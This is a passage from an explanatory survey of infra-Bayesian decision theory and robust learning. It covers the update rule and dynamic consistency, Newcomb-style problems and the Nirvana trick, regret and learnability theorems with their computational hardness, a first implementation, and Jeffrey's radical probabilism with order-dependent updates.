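For "tails" this gives 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5, and for "heads" it gives 0.25, as in the table. The constants are the same for every continuation and c₁ − c₀ is positive, so the agent ranks the continuations in the same order as the plans.

The normalised set contains one a-measure with b = 0.5 and another with b = 0, a difference that no credal set can represent. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences over actions.

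### When the rule reduces to Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent has a single distribution μ, with λ = 1 and b = 0. After the first step, b equals the expected payoff from the excluded outcomes. Call this k. Then c₀ = k and c₁ = μ(L) + k, where μ(L) is the probability of the observation. Normalising subtracts k and divides by μ(L), leaving

(μL / μ(L), 0)

This is Bayes' rule, and g no longer appears in it. The result also holds for a weighted mixture of hypotheses that each contain a single distribution.

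Conditioning each distribution separately is also correct when all the distributions agree on the probability of the observation and on the expected payoff from the outcomes it excludes. For example, suppose the agent hears that the ball is not red. Every distribution in the set gave red probability 1/3, so the excluded outcome adds the same constant to each b, and normalisation removes it.

### Beliefs that depend on payoffs

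In general, though, g does not drop out. If yellow pays y, where y is between 0 and 1, then after hearing "not yellow" the agent values red at 1/3 and black at 2y/3 before normalisation. It bets on black if y is above 1/2 and on red if y is below 1/2, even though it can no longer win the yellow prize.

Payoffs also affect how the agent learns which hypothesis is true. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the third part of Appel and Kosoy's 2020 sequence, gives an analogue of Bayes' theorem for a weighted mixture. The agent updates each hypothesis separately, multiplies its weight by that hypothesis's c₁ − c₀, which replaces the probability of the evidence, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the unknown mixture and to a hypothesis that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour. For the definite hypothesis, c₁ − c₀ is 2/3, the ordinary probability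 of "not yellow". For the unknown mixture, it is 1 if yellow pays 1 and 1/3 if yellow pays 0. Learning "not yellow" therefore raises the weight of the unknown mixture from 1/2 to 0.6 if yellow pays 1, but lowers it to 1/3 if yellow pays 0.

This is a drawback, because one attraction of Bayesianism is that it separates what an agent believes from what it wants. Two Bayesian scientists with the same prior and data have the same posterior, even if one of them has bet on the result. Two infra-Bayesians in that position may end up with different beliefs, and neither can simply adopt the other's conclusions. An infra-Bayesian agent also can't reuse its updated beliefs if its goals change. It has to return to its original beliefs and update them again on its recorded evidence, using a new g.

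The agent must also know what it would have done in the branches that did not occur. Suppose that in the coin game it would have mistakenly said "heads" when the coin landed tails. Then tails contributes 0 to its expected value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and the best reply to heads changes from "tails" to "heads". As adamShimi notes, the theory does not solve the problem of computing the utility of the other branches. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* treats complete knowledge of one's own policy as an ideal that real agents do not meet.

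The pair of urn games is the best argument for accepting this drawback. The agent's best plan changes with the yellow prize, so an agent that keeps both the maximin rule and its plans must let the prize influence its later choices. It could avoid updating altogether by fixing a complete policy at the start, but it would then have to choose a reply to every possible history, most of which never occur. The dependence on g also arises only where the agent has Knightian uncertainty, and vanishes for a single distribution. Performance guarantees for learning algorithms are usually stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an agent that abandons its initial plan may lose them.

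That makes the rule reasonable for an agent that uses its beliefs only to guide its own choices, but much less attractive for one that wants to report what the evidence shows. Dynamic consistency itself can also be criticised, because an agent that has become better at reasoning since it made its plan has a good reason to change that plan, and the update rule gives it no way to do so.

### Newcomb's problem

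Keeping track of the other branches also helps an agent deal with a policy-dependent environment. In such an environment, what happens next depends on what the agent would do in situations that may never arise, as well as on what it has done and seen. This can happen, for instance, when someone is predicting the agent's behaviour.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot alter their contents and the transparent box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually find the million.

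A simple maximin agent would take both boxes. If its hypothesis is only that the opaque box may be full or empty, then Murphy, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case, leaves that box empty whatever the agent does. The agent then gets $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only the opaque one. This hypothesis leaves out the link between the agent's policy and the contents of the box.

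Appel and Kosoy restore the link with what they call the Nirvana trick. They replace the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy it might predict. Each environment has its prediction built in, and the opaque box is full or empty accordingly. They add a rule that if the agent ever acts against the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite or maximal reward. Murphy sees the agent's policy and picks the environment.

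| Agent's policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts two boxes | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never picks an environment that sends it to Nirvana. Only the environments whose predictions are correct remain, so the agent takes one box.

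The Nirvana trick only excludes the combinations that contradict the hypothesis, and the agent does not expect to reach Nirvana. The trick fits the mathematical convention that the greatest lower bound of an empty set is the highest value on the scale, since the set has no member to lower it. If no outcome is consistent with both the hypothesis and the agent's action, a worst-case rule therefore gives that action the maximum score.

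The predictor need not be perfect. If it errs with probability e, taking one box is worth (1 − e) · $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + e · $1,000,000. The agent takes one box as long as e is below 0.4995.

A reader of the post *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks like evidential decision theory with zero credence in wrong predictions. According to the reply, that is right for Newcomb's problem, but the two theories differ in counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for, say, $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

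Suppose the coin lands tails. An evidential agent that has conditioned on the toss considers only the $100 cost of paying, so it refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent still counts the branch where the coin landed heads. Weighted by probability, a policy of paying gains $5,000 from heads and loses $50 from tails, for an expected total of $4,950. A policy of refusing earns nothing, so the agent pays.

Updateless decision theory gives the same answer. In that theory, the agent picks the policy that looks best from its initial standpoint and then follows it, even if the evidence makes a different action look better. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that, for a set S of policy-dependent environments, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy π that maximises

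min { expected utility of π in e : e in S }

If S contains a single environment, this is exactly the updateless choice. The update rule lets the agent make that choice one step at a time. adamShimi stresses that the agreement with updateless decision theory follows from maximising worst-case expected utility over the whole plan, and that Appel and Kosoy did not build infra-Bayesianism to reproduce it.

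Whether this counts in the theory's favour depends on one's view of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent gives away $100 after learning that it will get nothing in return. A critic can say that the agent is sacrificing its actual interests for a possibility it knows to be false. A defender can answer that agents who pay earn more on average over many tosses. The theorem shows that infra-Bayesian agents pay, but it does not settle whether they should.

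### Predictions that the agent cannot refute

The Nirvana trick works only if the agent has some chance to disprove any false prediction. In a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the first box contains $1. A perfect predictor puts $100 in the second if it foresees that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

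Murphy can defeat this policy by picking the environment in which the agent is predicted to always take both boxes. The large box is then empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1. The prediction was wrong about what the agent would do if the large box were full, but the agent never sees it full. The best policy therefore has a worst case of $1, the same as always taking both boxes.

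Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that they would pay him on reaching the city. If he wrongly predicts that they would refuse, he leaves them there, and they never get the chance to show that they would have paid.

A small chance of error solves the problem if Nirvana is worth an infinite amount. Suppose the predictor fills or empties the box wrongly 1% of the time. If Murphy picks the false prediction, the agent has a 1% chance of seeing a full box, taking only that box and going to Nirvana. Murphy must avoid that, so the best policy is worth 0.99 · $100 + 0.01 · $1 = $99.01. If Nirvana is worth only $101, the most that the game can pay, a 1% chance of it is too small to deter Murphy from the false prediction. The same policy then has a worst case of 0.99 · $1 + 0.01 · $101 = $2, which is equal to that of always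 taking both boxes.

Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis pseudocausal if, roughly, a mispredicted agent always has some chance of reaching a situation that exposes the error. The original Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are both pseudocausal. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal if the predictor is imperfect, but not if it is perfect. A hypothesis can still describe the perfect-predictor version by listing the outcome of each policy directly, but no set of ordinary environments represents it. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* studies agents that face Newcombian problems repeatedly, and states a theorem giving a sufficient condition for infra-Bayesian decision theory to approximate the optimal decision. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introductory sequence, identifies this condition as pseudocausality.

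### The conditions for dynamic consistency

The dynamic consistency theorem in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* shows that if two policies differ only in what the agent does after a particular history, the agent ranks them the same way before and after updating on that history, including ties. This requires the agent to calculate the value of the other branches using its actual utility function and the policy it would have followed there. Since the two policies agree in those other branches, the theorem does not rule out mistakes there, such as saying "heads" when the coin lands tails.

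Normalisation must also be possible, which requires c₁ to be greater than c₀. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, that the agent remembers its history, and that its policy is deterministic. If Nirvana is infinitely valuable, an agent that randomised would have some chance of contradicting any definite prediction, and even a tiny chance would make its expected reward infinite. To let an agent toss a coin, the theory puts the coin in the environment and treats tossing it as an action. The theory can then also model a coin that is biased or that a predictor can read.

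Finally, each hypothesis must satisfy nine technical conditions, most of which resemble the conditions on infradistributions, such as closure and convexity. The condition that most restricts policy-dependence requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have only a small effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, it allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to do so forever, because then a change of policy in any round, however distant, would empty the box today. The theorem on updateless decision theory needs a similar condition, which holds whenever the set contains finitely many environments that each satisfy it.

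Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. That is a fair description of how the agent handles the pseudocausal problems once it has the right hypothesis. But *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes starting with the right hypothesis as, in a sense, cheating. An agent in the real world would have to discover that someone was predicting it, and dynamic consistency alone does not ensure that it could.

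## What can an infra-Bayesian agent be guaranteed to achieve?

An agent that does not know which of its hypotheses is true must learn while it acts, and it usually loses some reward as a result. Learning theorists measure this loss by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward a stated benchmark would have earned or guaranteed. The choice of benchmark matters here because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves part of the environment unspecified, so it does not determine how much reward the best policy would earn.

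### Two benchmarks

In Aryal and colleagues' bandit, the first arm's reward probability can vary between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. If an agent chooses the second arm 1,000 times while the first arm's probability stays at 0.7 and the second's at 0.4, it earns about 400, whereas the first arm would have earned about 700. Its regret is therefore about 300 relative to the best fixed action in hindsight, the usual benchmark when an environment can change unpredictably, and grows by 0.3 a round. But no policy could have guaranteed more than 400, since both arms might have been at their minimum. The agent's regret relative to this guaranteed value is zero.

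Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the second benchmark. A model M assigns each action a credal set over what the agent may observe, and the observation and the action together determine the reward. Let V be the highest lower expectation that any action has under M. Over T rounds,

regret against M = T · V − min { expected total reward in θ : θ is consistent with M }

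An environment θ is consistent with M if, in every round and after any history, it draws the observation from a distribution that M allows for the chosen action. That distribution can depend on the agent's earlier actions.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy describes accepting this weaker notion of regret as a trade-off for assuming less about the environment. The stronger benchmark is often unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of reinforcement learning problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

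The weaker benchmark is less pessimistic than it looks, because more than one model can be true at once. An agent with low regret against every model in its class earns nearly as much as the best guarantee from any true model. If the class in the bandit example also contained the model "the first arm always pays out with probability at least 0.7", and that model were true, a low-regret agent would eventually earn about 0.7 a round. Aryal and colleagues' agent never switched arms because its only hypothesis was the pair of ranges.

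### Traps and learnability

An agent may be unable to achieve even the guaranteed value if a mistake is irreversible. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, and the first press is final. One button gives a reward of 1 in each of the next T rounds and the other gives nothing. If the agent presses the left button with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if the left button is the good one and pT if the right one is. At least one of these is T/2 or more. Experience cannot help, because the agent only learns which button is good after it can no longer switch.

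Learning theorists call such a mistake a trap, and they call a class of hypotheses learnable if a single method can make the average regret per round tend to zero as T grows, whichever hypothesis is true. Neither a Bayesian nor an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a class with unknown traps. The theorems described below avoid traps by dividing the agent's life into rounds or episodes. Each round offers the same actions with the same credal sets, so no past mistake can lower the guarantee. The theorems therefore do not cover a robot that might break itself.

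When a class is learnable, the infra-Bayesian decision rule is enough to learn it. Suppose some policy has an average regret of at most ε under every hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian agent maximises the weighted sum of its guaranteed rewards, which is the same as minimising the weighted sum of its regrets, so that sum is also at most ε. None of the regrets is negative, because no policy can guarantee more than the best guarantee. Each term P(h) · regret(h) is therefore at most ε, which gives

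regret(h) ≤ ε / P(h)

For example, if ε is 0.0001 and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 a round. To prove that the agent learns, we only need to find one algorithm with low regret. This argument leaves out the possibly enormous amount of computation needed to find the optimal policy.

### Finitely many hypotheses

When the hypothesis class is finite and the episodes are separate, the agent can use an existing algorithm. It first finds the policy with the best guarantee for each of the n hypotheses. The agent then treats these n policies as the arms of an adversarial bandit, in which the rewards may change arbitrarily from one round to the next. Exp3, a standard algorithm for such bandits, picks arms at random and shifts probability towards those that have given high rewards. Its regret against the best arm in hindsight is of order √(nT), ignoring logarithmic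 factors.

One of the arms is the best policy for the true hypothesis, and it earns at least V per episode in expectation whatever the environment does. The agent's expected total is therefore at least T · V minus a term of order √(nT). With n = 100 hypotheses and T = 1,000,000 episodes, that term is about 10,000, or 0.01 per episode.

With a million hypotheses, however, the term is also a million, so the bound is vacuous. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) call this approach hopeless for large classes, even finite ones. For small classes, the approach is better than anything specific to infra-Bayesianism, because Exp3's guarantee against the best arm holds even if every hypothesis is false.

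### Infinitely many actions

An agent can cope with infinitely many actions if trying one of them reveals something about the others. In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, which later papers call robust bandits, each hypothesis is a point z in a space of dimension Z. For each arm x, it allows the outcome distributions μ that satisfy a set of equations

F(x, z, μ) = 0

where F is linear in z and in μ separately. In her traffic-light example, z contains the unknown expected numbers of trips, and the equations require each day's distribution of traffic to match them.

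Her algorithm, IUCB, extends UCB, a standard method for ordinary bandits that computes an optimistic estimate of each arm's reward and picks the arm with the highest estimate. If that estimate is right, the agent has chosen well, and if it is too high, the agent receives less reward than estimated and lowers it, which cannot happen very often. IUCB is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves unspecified.

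As Appel and Kosoy restate it, the resulting regret is at most of order

Z² · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WT)

up to logarithmic factors. W is the dimension of the space in which F takes its values, roughly the number of equations. The sine depends on the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of probability distributions, and R resembles a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. The bound does not depend on the number of arms or outcomes. It can still be very large if the solutions nearly run along the boundary.

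In the traffic-light example, regret after T days is of order √T, so the average daily loss falls to a tenth when the number of days grows a hundredfold. Ordinary stochastic bandits do not cover this example, because the split between beach and cinema trips fluctuates unpredictably. Adversarial bandits do not cover it either, because there are infinitely many settings and drivers may abruptly change their behaviour when a light's duration crosses a threshold. When there is a positive gap between the best arm and the relevant alternatives, Kosoy improves the regret bound to a power of log T.

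### When is a class learnable?

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any class of such models. Episodic reinforcement learning is a special case, in which the "action" is a whole policy for the episode and the "observation" is everything that happens during it.

Their main tool is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary single-valued models. In each round, a good algorithm should either earn close to the guaranteed value or learn something that helps it tell the models apart. Suppose the agent's current estimate is M̂ and it draws its action from a distribution p. The agent should do well under every model that is so close to M̂, on the actions p favours, that the next observation will hardly distinguish the two. The coefficient is the largest shortfall that any of these models can produce when the agent chooses p as well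 as possible. The parameter ε sets how close a model must be to count.

Appel and Kosoy make three changes to handle credal sets. First, closeness runs in one direction: M̂ is close to M if every distribution in M̂ is near some distribution in M. An environment that uses only part of what M allows is still consistent with M. Second, they measure the shortfall from M's guaranteed value using the reward expected under M̂. The original coefficient uses the reward expected under M, but for a credal set that is only a worst case, and the actual environment may pay more. Third, the cut-off is gradual, so that a model at twice the permitted squared distance counts for half. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), and prove that their algorithm satisfies

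regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the agent's estimates, α limits how much they overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. A small β implies a small α for ordinary models, but not for credal sets. Suppose that under the true model, an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The actual average is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is compatible with the model, but it overstates the reward in every round.

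Appel and Kosoy bound both quantities with an estimator that works like a prediction market. For a finite class H, β is at most ln(2|H|/δ) and α is of order √T. With a million models and a δ of 0.001, the bound on β is only about 21. Estimation error therefore stays small even for large classes, though dec(ε) may still be large.

They also prove a lower bound, but it does not meet the upper one. Leaving out the cost of estimation, the two compare as follows:

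| dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the middle row, the best achievable regret after a million rounds could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 32,000, ignoring constants. The bounds still determine whether a class is learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1. A class is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and an estimator with sublinear errors exists. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every such power, the class is not learnable in this sense.

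Applied to imprecise linear bandits, the theory replaces the factor Z² in the 2024 bound with Z. For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions per state and T episodes of length H, it gives regret of order

H · √(S³AT)

The earlier bound was of order H² · (SAT²)^(1/3), with one factor of H due to a different assumption about the size of rewards. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S. If we ignore that factor of H, along with constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions. The improvement matters for the theory, but few agents would run for enough episodes to benefit from it.

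### Counting mistakes instead of reward

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies an agent that only makes predictions. Each hypothesis assigns every situation x a set of labels that may occur, without any probabilities. For a car at rest, for example, the set might include staying still and moving off, but exclude any acceleration beyond the engine's power. The learner predicts a set of labels α and then sees one label y. With h* for the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct if

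y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

A prediction is overconfident if it leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. The learner may never discover an underconfident mistake, because a label that doesn't appear might still have been possible.

In classical online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning with finitely many labels has a third possibility, growth of order √N up to logarithmic factors.

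One of her examples has the labels 0 and 1 and a hypothesis for each whole number k, which says that only 1 can occur in situation k and that either label can occur elsewhere. Suppose a situation keeps recurring and the label is always 1. If the learner goes on predicting {0, 1}, every prediction may be an underconfident mistake. If it switches to {1} after m rounds, a 0 may appear, which is an overconfident mistake, and the same can then happen in another situation. Each overconfident mistake takes at least m + 1 rounds to set up, so the total number of mistakes is at most

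m + N/(m + 1)

With 10,000 rounds and m = 100, that is at most 199. No learner can keep the number below √N, which is 100 here.

Two quantities determine the type of growth. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best classical learner, and Kosoy defines an ambiguous version for sets of labels. If the ambiguous dimension is finite, it equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case over a long enough run. If the ordinary dimension is also infinite when each set is treated as a single label, the learner can be wrong in every round. The √N case arises when only the ambiguous dimension is infinite.

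Partial hypotheses can also be much harder to learn than classical ones when the class is finite. If one of 1,000 classical hypotheses is true, a learner can make at most nine mistakes. If the example above is limited to 1,000 situations, it gives a class of 1,000 partial hypotheses on which an adversary can force 999 mistakes.

### Which cases are computationally feasible?

The 2024 and 2025 theorems on bandits limit how much reward an agent loses but not how long it takes to choose an action. Kosoy and Pathak give the first robust bandit algorithm of this type that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

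In their setting, the arms x and the outcomes y are points in two Euclidean balls (a ball is a disc in two dimensions and a solid sphere in three). The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of equations that the average outcome must satisfy:

Cy + Bx + d = 0

The solutions must also not come close to merely touching the surface of the outcome ball. The algorithm's regret is then of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the minimum.

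In a simpler version of the algorithm, the agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains the combinations of arm and average outcome it currently considers possible.

1. For each arm, the agent finds the lowest reward among the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, and it picks the arm for which this is highest. If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, it tries that arm instead.
2. It plays the arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
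3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

Each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them, and the agent loses at most n rounds of reward for each. In all other blocks, the average reward falls short of the guaranteed value by at most about 1/√n. Total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes the regret about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. The final version ends a block as soon as the outcomes stray too far from what the agent expected, which reduces the regret to about 1,000. The agent never has to learn about outcomes that the environment doesn't produce.

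Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T, and they drafted the appendix proofs with the help of AI models. The paper appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

Small changes to the setting make the problem hard:

| Arms | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Polynomial time |
| Simplex | Ball | Polynomial time, using Exp3 |
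| Ball | Simplex | NP-hard |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball, but the arm may change the coefficients C | NP-hard |

The NP-hardness results are conditional. If a randomised polynomial-time learner had regret of at most a polynomial times T^(1−a), for some fixed a above 0, then NP would be contained in BPP, meaning that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A deterministic polynomial-time learner with the same bound would imply P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that neither is true.

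In these three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. If the arms form a cube, for instance, each corner can represent a way of splitting a network into two groups, and the best arm gives the split with the most links between the groups. Finding that split is an NP-complete problem called MAX-CUT.

Learning can be hard even when the best arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, the hypothesis is a hidden group of k points, and the best arm names that group. In every round, the environment shows the learner the same network, which is consistent with any group of k points that are all linked to one another. To earn the guaranteed reward, the learner must find such a group, which is the NP-complete problem CLIQUE. An efficient randomised learner would imply NP = RP, where RP is the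 class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes".

This kind of hardness concerns the worst instances in a family, so an approximate method might still do well on typical ones. A simplex is the natural shape for credal sets over finitely many outcomes, because each of its points can represent a list of probabilities that sum to 1. But the efficient case is narrow: the traffic light settings and drug doses in Kosoy's examples both range over boxes, which are polytopes, and the new algorithm covers neither example.

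### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues describe their 2026 program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, keeping only the corners of the set that can determine a lower expectation. The first step of the infra-Bayesian update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it adds no corners to the list.

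In the bandit with unknown, changing probabilities, they compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian agent certain that the first arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4 always picks the first. If the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, its expected loss per round is 0.5 relative to the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's expected loss is never more than 0.3. The comparison is weak, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have matched the infra-Bayesian agent.

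The experiment with safe and risky worlds used more realistic baselines. One Bayesian agent always took the action with the highest expected reward. Another used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agents put the chance of a risky world at 1%, the catastrophe rate was 65% for the first, 64.5% for the second and 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Random exploration therefore did little to correct a bad prior. An agent that lost 1,000 could continue playing, so the catastrophe was not a trap in the learning-theoretic sense.

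Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box earns 10q dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10q, so taking one box is better when q is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy on each side of this threshold. It had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule but not its ability to learn that someone was predicting it.

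All these problems have finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and they are stateless, meaning that one round's action does not change the situation in the next. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds. In the bandit with changing probabilities, this is because they measure regret against the best policy for the true environment. The agent's expected regret is never positive when measured against the guaranteed value of 0.4 a round.

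### What is left of realizability

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it. Appel and Kosoy claim only that it becomes "much weaker and more realistic", and Kosoy and Pathak state that the class must still contain a true, though partial, hypothesis. Each regret bound applies to models consistent with the environment, so the bounds give no guarantee if every model in the class is false.

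Adding a model that allows every distribution would meet the requirement trivially, but a useful guarantee needs a true model that rules something out. Under the model in the traffic example, the expected number of trips on the third road is the same every day. If the city slowly grows, the model is false, even if it fitted the first year well. A designer can replace the constant with a range, but this lowers the guaranteed value, and growth may eventually push the expected number of trips outside any range chosen in advance.

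The weaker assumption helps most when the environment contains other agents. Suppose two players each try to learn the other's strategy, using a class of possible strategies as hypotheses. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player's hypotheses exclude the other's actual strategy. In a repeated zero-sum game, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the payoffs without specifying the opponent's strategy, so it can be true even if the opponent is far more sophisticated than the agent. The agent is then guaranteed a payoff close to the value of the game. This guarantee is much less useful if the other player would have cooperated, because it covers only what the agent can secure against an adversary.

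Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the environment and requires only that the agent do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. Exp3 achieves this when there are few strategies, but Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning it usually takes too much data to be practical. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy leaves for future work the case where every hypothesis is false, and reports that preliminary attempts to apply the classical methods to it did not succeed.

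The theorems also take the class of models as given. Appel and Kosoy imagine a household robot that uses ordinary probabilities to describe objects and credal sets to describe people. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent hypotheses that were correct by construction, so their experiments do not test whether anyone could find the right sets for such a robot.

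## What does radical probabilism keep, and what does it give up?

An infra-Bayesian agent replaces Bayes' rule with another rule, which determines its new beliefs from its old beliefs, its observation and its payoffs. According to radical probabilism, a rational agent can sometimes change its beliefs without following any such rule. Richard Jeffrey had been working on the underlying ideas since his 1957 doctoral thesis, and his *Curriculum Vitae* traces the name to his 1992 book *Probability and the Art of Judgment*.

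### Evidence that nobody can put into words

Jeffrey called himself a Bayesian because he thought agents should maximise expected utility, not because he thought they should always update by Bayes' rule. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he objects that Bayes' rule needs a proposition to condition on, and that often nobody can supply one. He borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. She knows that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two equally likely. When she hears the voice, she becomes 90% sure that it is Gielgud.

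Something definite about the sound justified the change, but the listener cannot describe it and would not recognise someone else's correct description. The listener is certain of having heard a voice, but that is not evidence that the voice was Gielgud's. Jeffrey thinks the change can still be rational, since people recognise faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same way.

Jeffrey's rule handles such cases. It drops the requirement that the agent become certain of something but keeps rigidity, the condition that probabilities conditional on the proposition in question stay the same. With P for the old probabilities, Q for the new ones, and G and O for the two actors,

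Q(H) = Q(G) · P(H | G) + Q(O) · P(H | O)

In Jeffrey's example, H is the claim that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, who was married to Olivier. Suppose the listener gives H probability 0.95 if the reader is Olivier and 0.05 if he is Gielgud. H has probability 0.5 before the record plays and 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.14 afterwards. If Q(G) were 1, the formula would reduce to Bayes' rule.

Jeffrey did not think this rule was universally valid either. It gives the right answer only if the listener learns nothing new from the voice about how each actor felt about Leigh. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley (2005) argues that a change in conditional beliefs can be basic, meaning it need not follow from learning any fact. He concludes that methods of conditioning are tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

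Jeffrey's view was looser in one respect than the version Demski presents. A person might give A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.8 without having a definite probability for "A and B", which the axioms only require to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Jeffrey therefore represented a state of belief by a set of probability functions and conditioned each one separately. Demski keeps a single coherent distribution at each moment and gives the theory a new motivation. Jeffrey's examples are about uncertain perception, whereas *Radical Probabilism* is mainly about an agent that has more time to think. Demski writes that he can't really imagine being very interested in the view without that motivation.

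### When the order of updates matters

Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever of two facts the agent learns first, but the result of Jeffrey's rule can depend on the order of the updates. In Demski's example, two correlated propositions, A and B, each have probability 50%. The agent raises B to 60% and then A to 60%. The table compares this with the opposite order and with a method called virtual evidence.

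| Probabilities (%) | A and B | B only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| After raising B to 60% | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| After then raising A to 60% | 41.5 | 20 | 18.5 | 20 |
| Opposite order: A to 60%, then B to 60% | 41.5 | 18.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Virtual evidence of 3:2 for each, in either order | 42.9 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The first update multiplies the two cells in which B is true by 60/50 and the other two by 40/50. Because A and B are correlated, this also raises A to 52%. The second update therefore raises A by only 8 points, compared with 10 for B in the first. A and B are interchangeable in the starting table, but the agent ends with A at 60% and B at 61.5%. Reversing the order of the updates swaps the two final figures.

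Virtual evidence avoids this by specifying the strength of the evidence instead of the final probability. Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, recommended the method, and Jeffrey came to favour it too. The agent acts as if it had learned some unstated proposition that is 3/2 times as likely if B is true as if B is false. It multiplies the B cells by 3 and the others by 2, then rescales the total to 100%. The result is the same as raising B to 60%. If the agent then does the same for A, the combined multipliers for the four cells are 9, 6, 6 and 4. This gives 270, 120, 120 and 120, which rescale to about 43%, 19%, 19% and 19%. Updating on A first gives the same result, because the combined multipliers are the same in either order.

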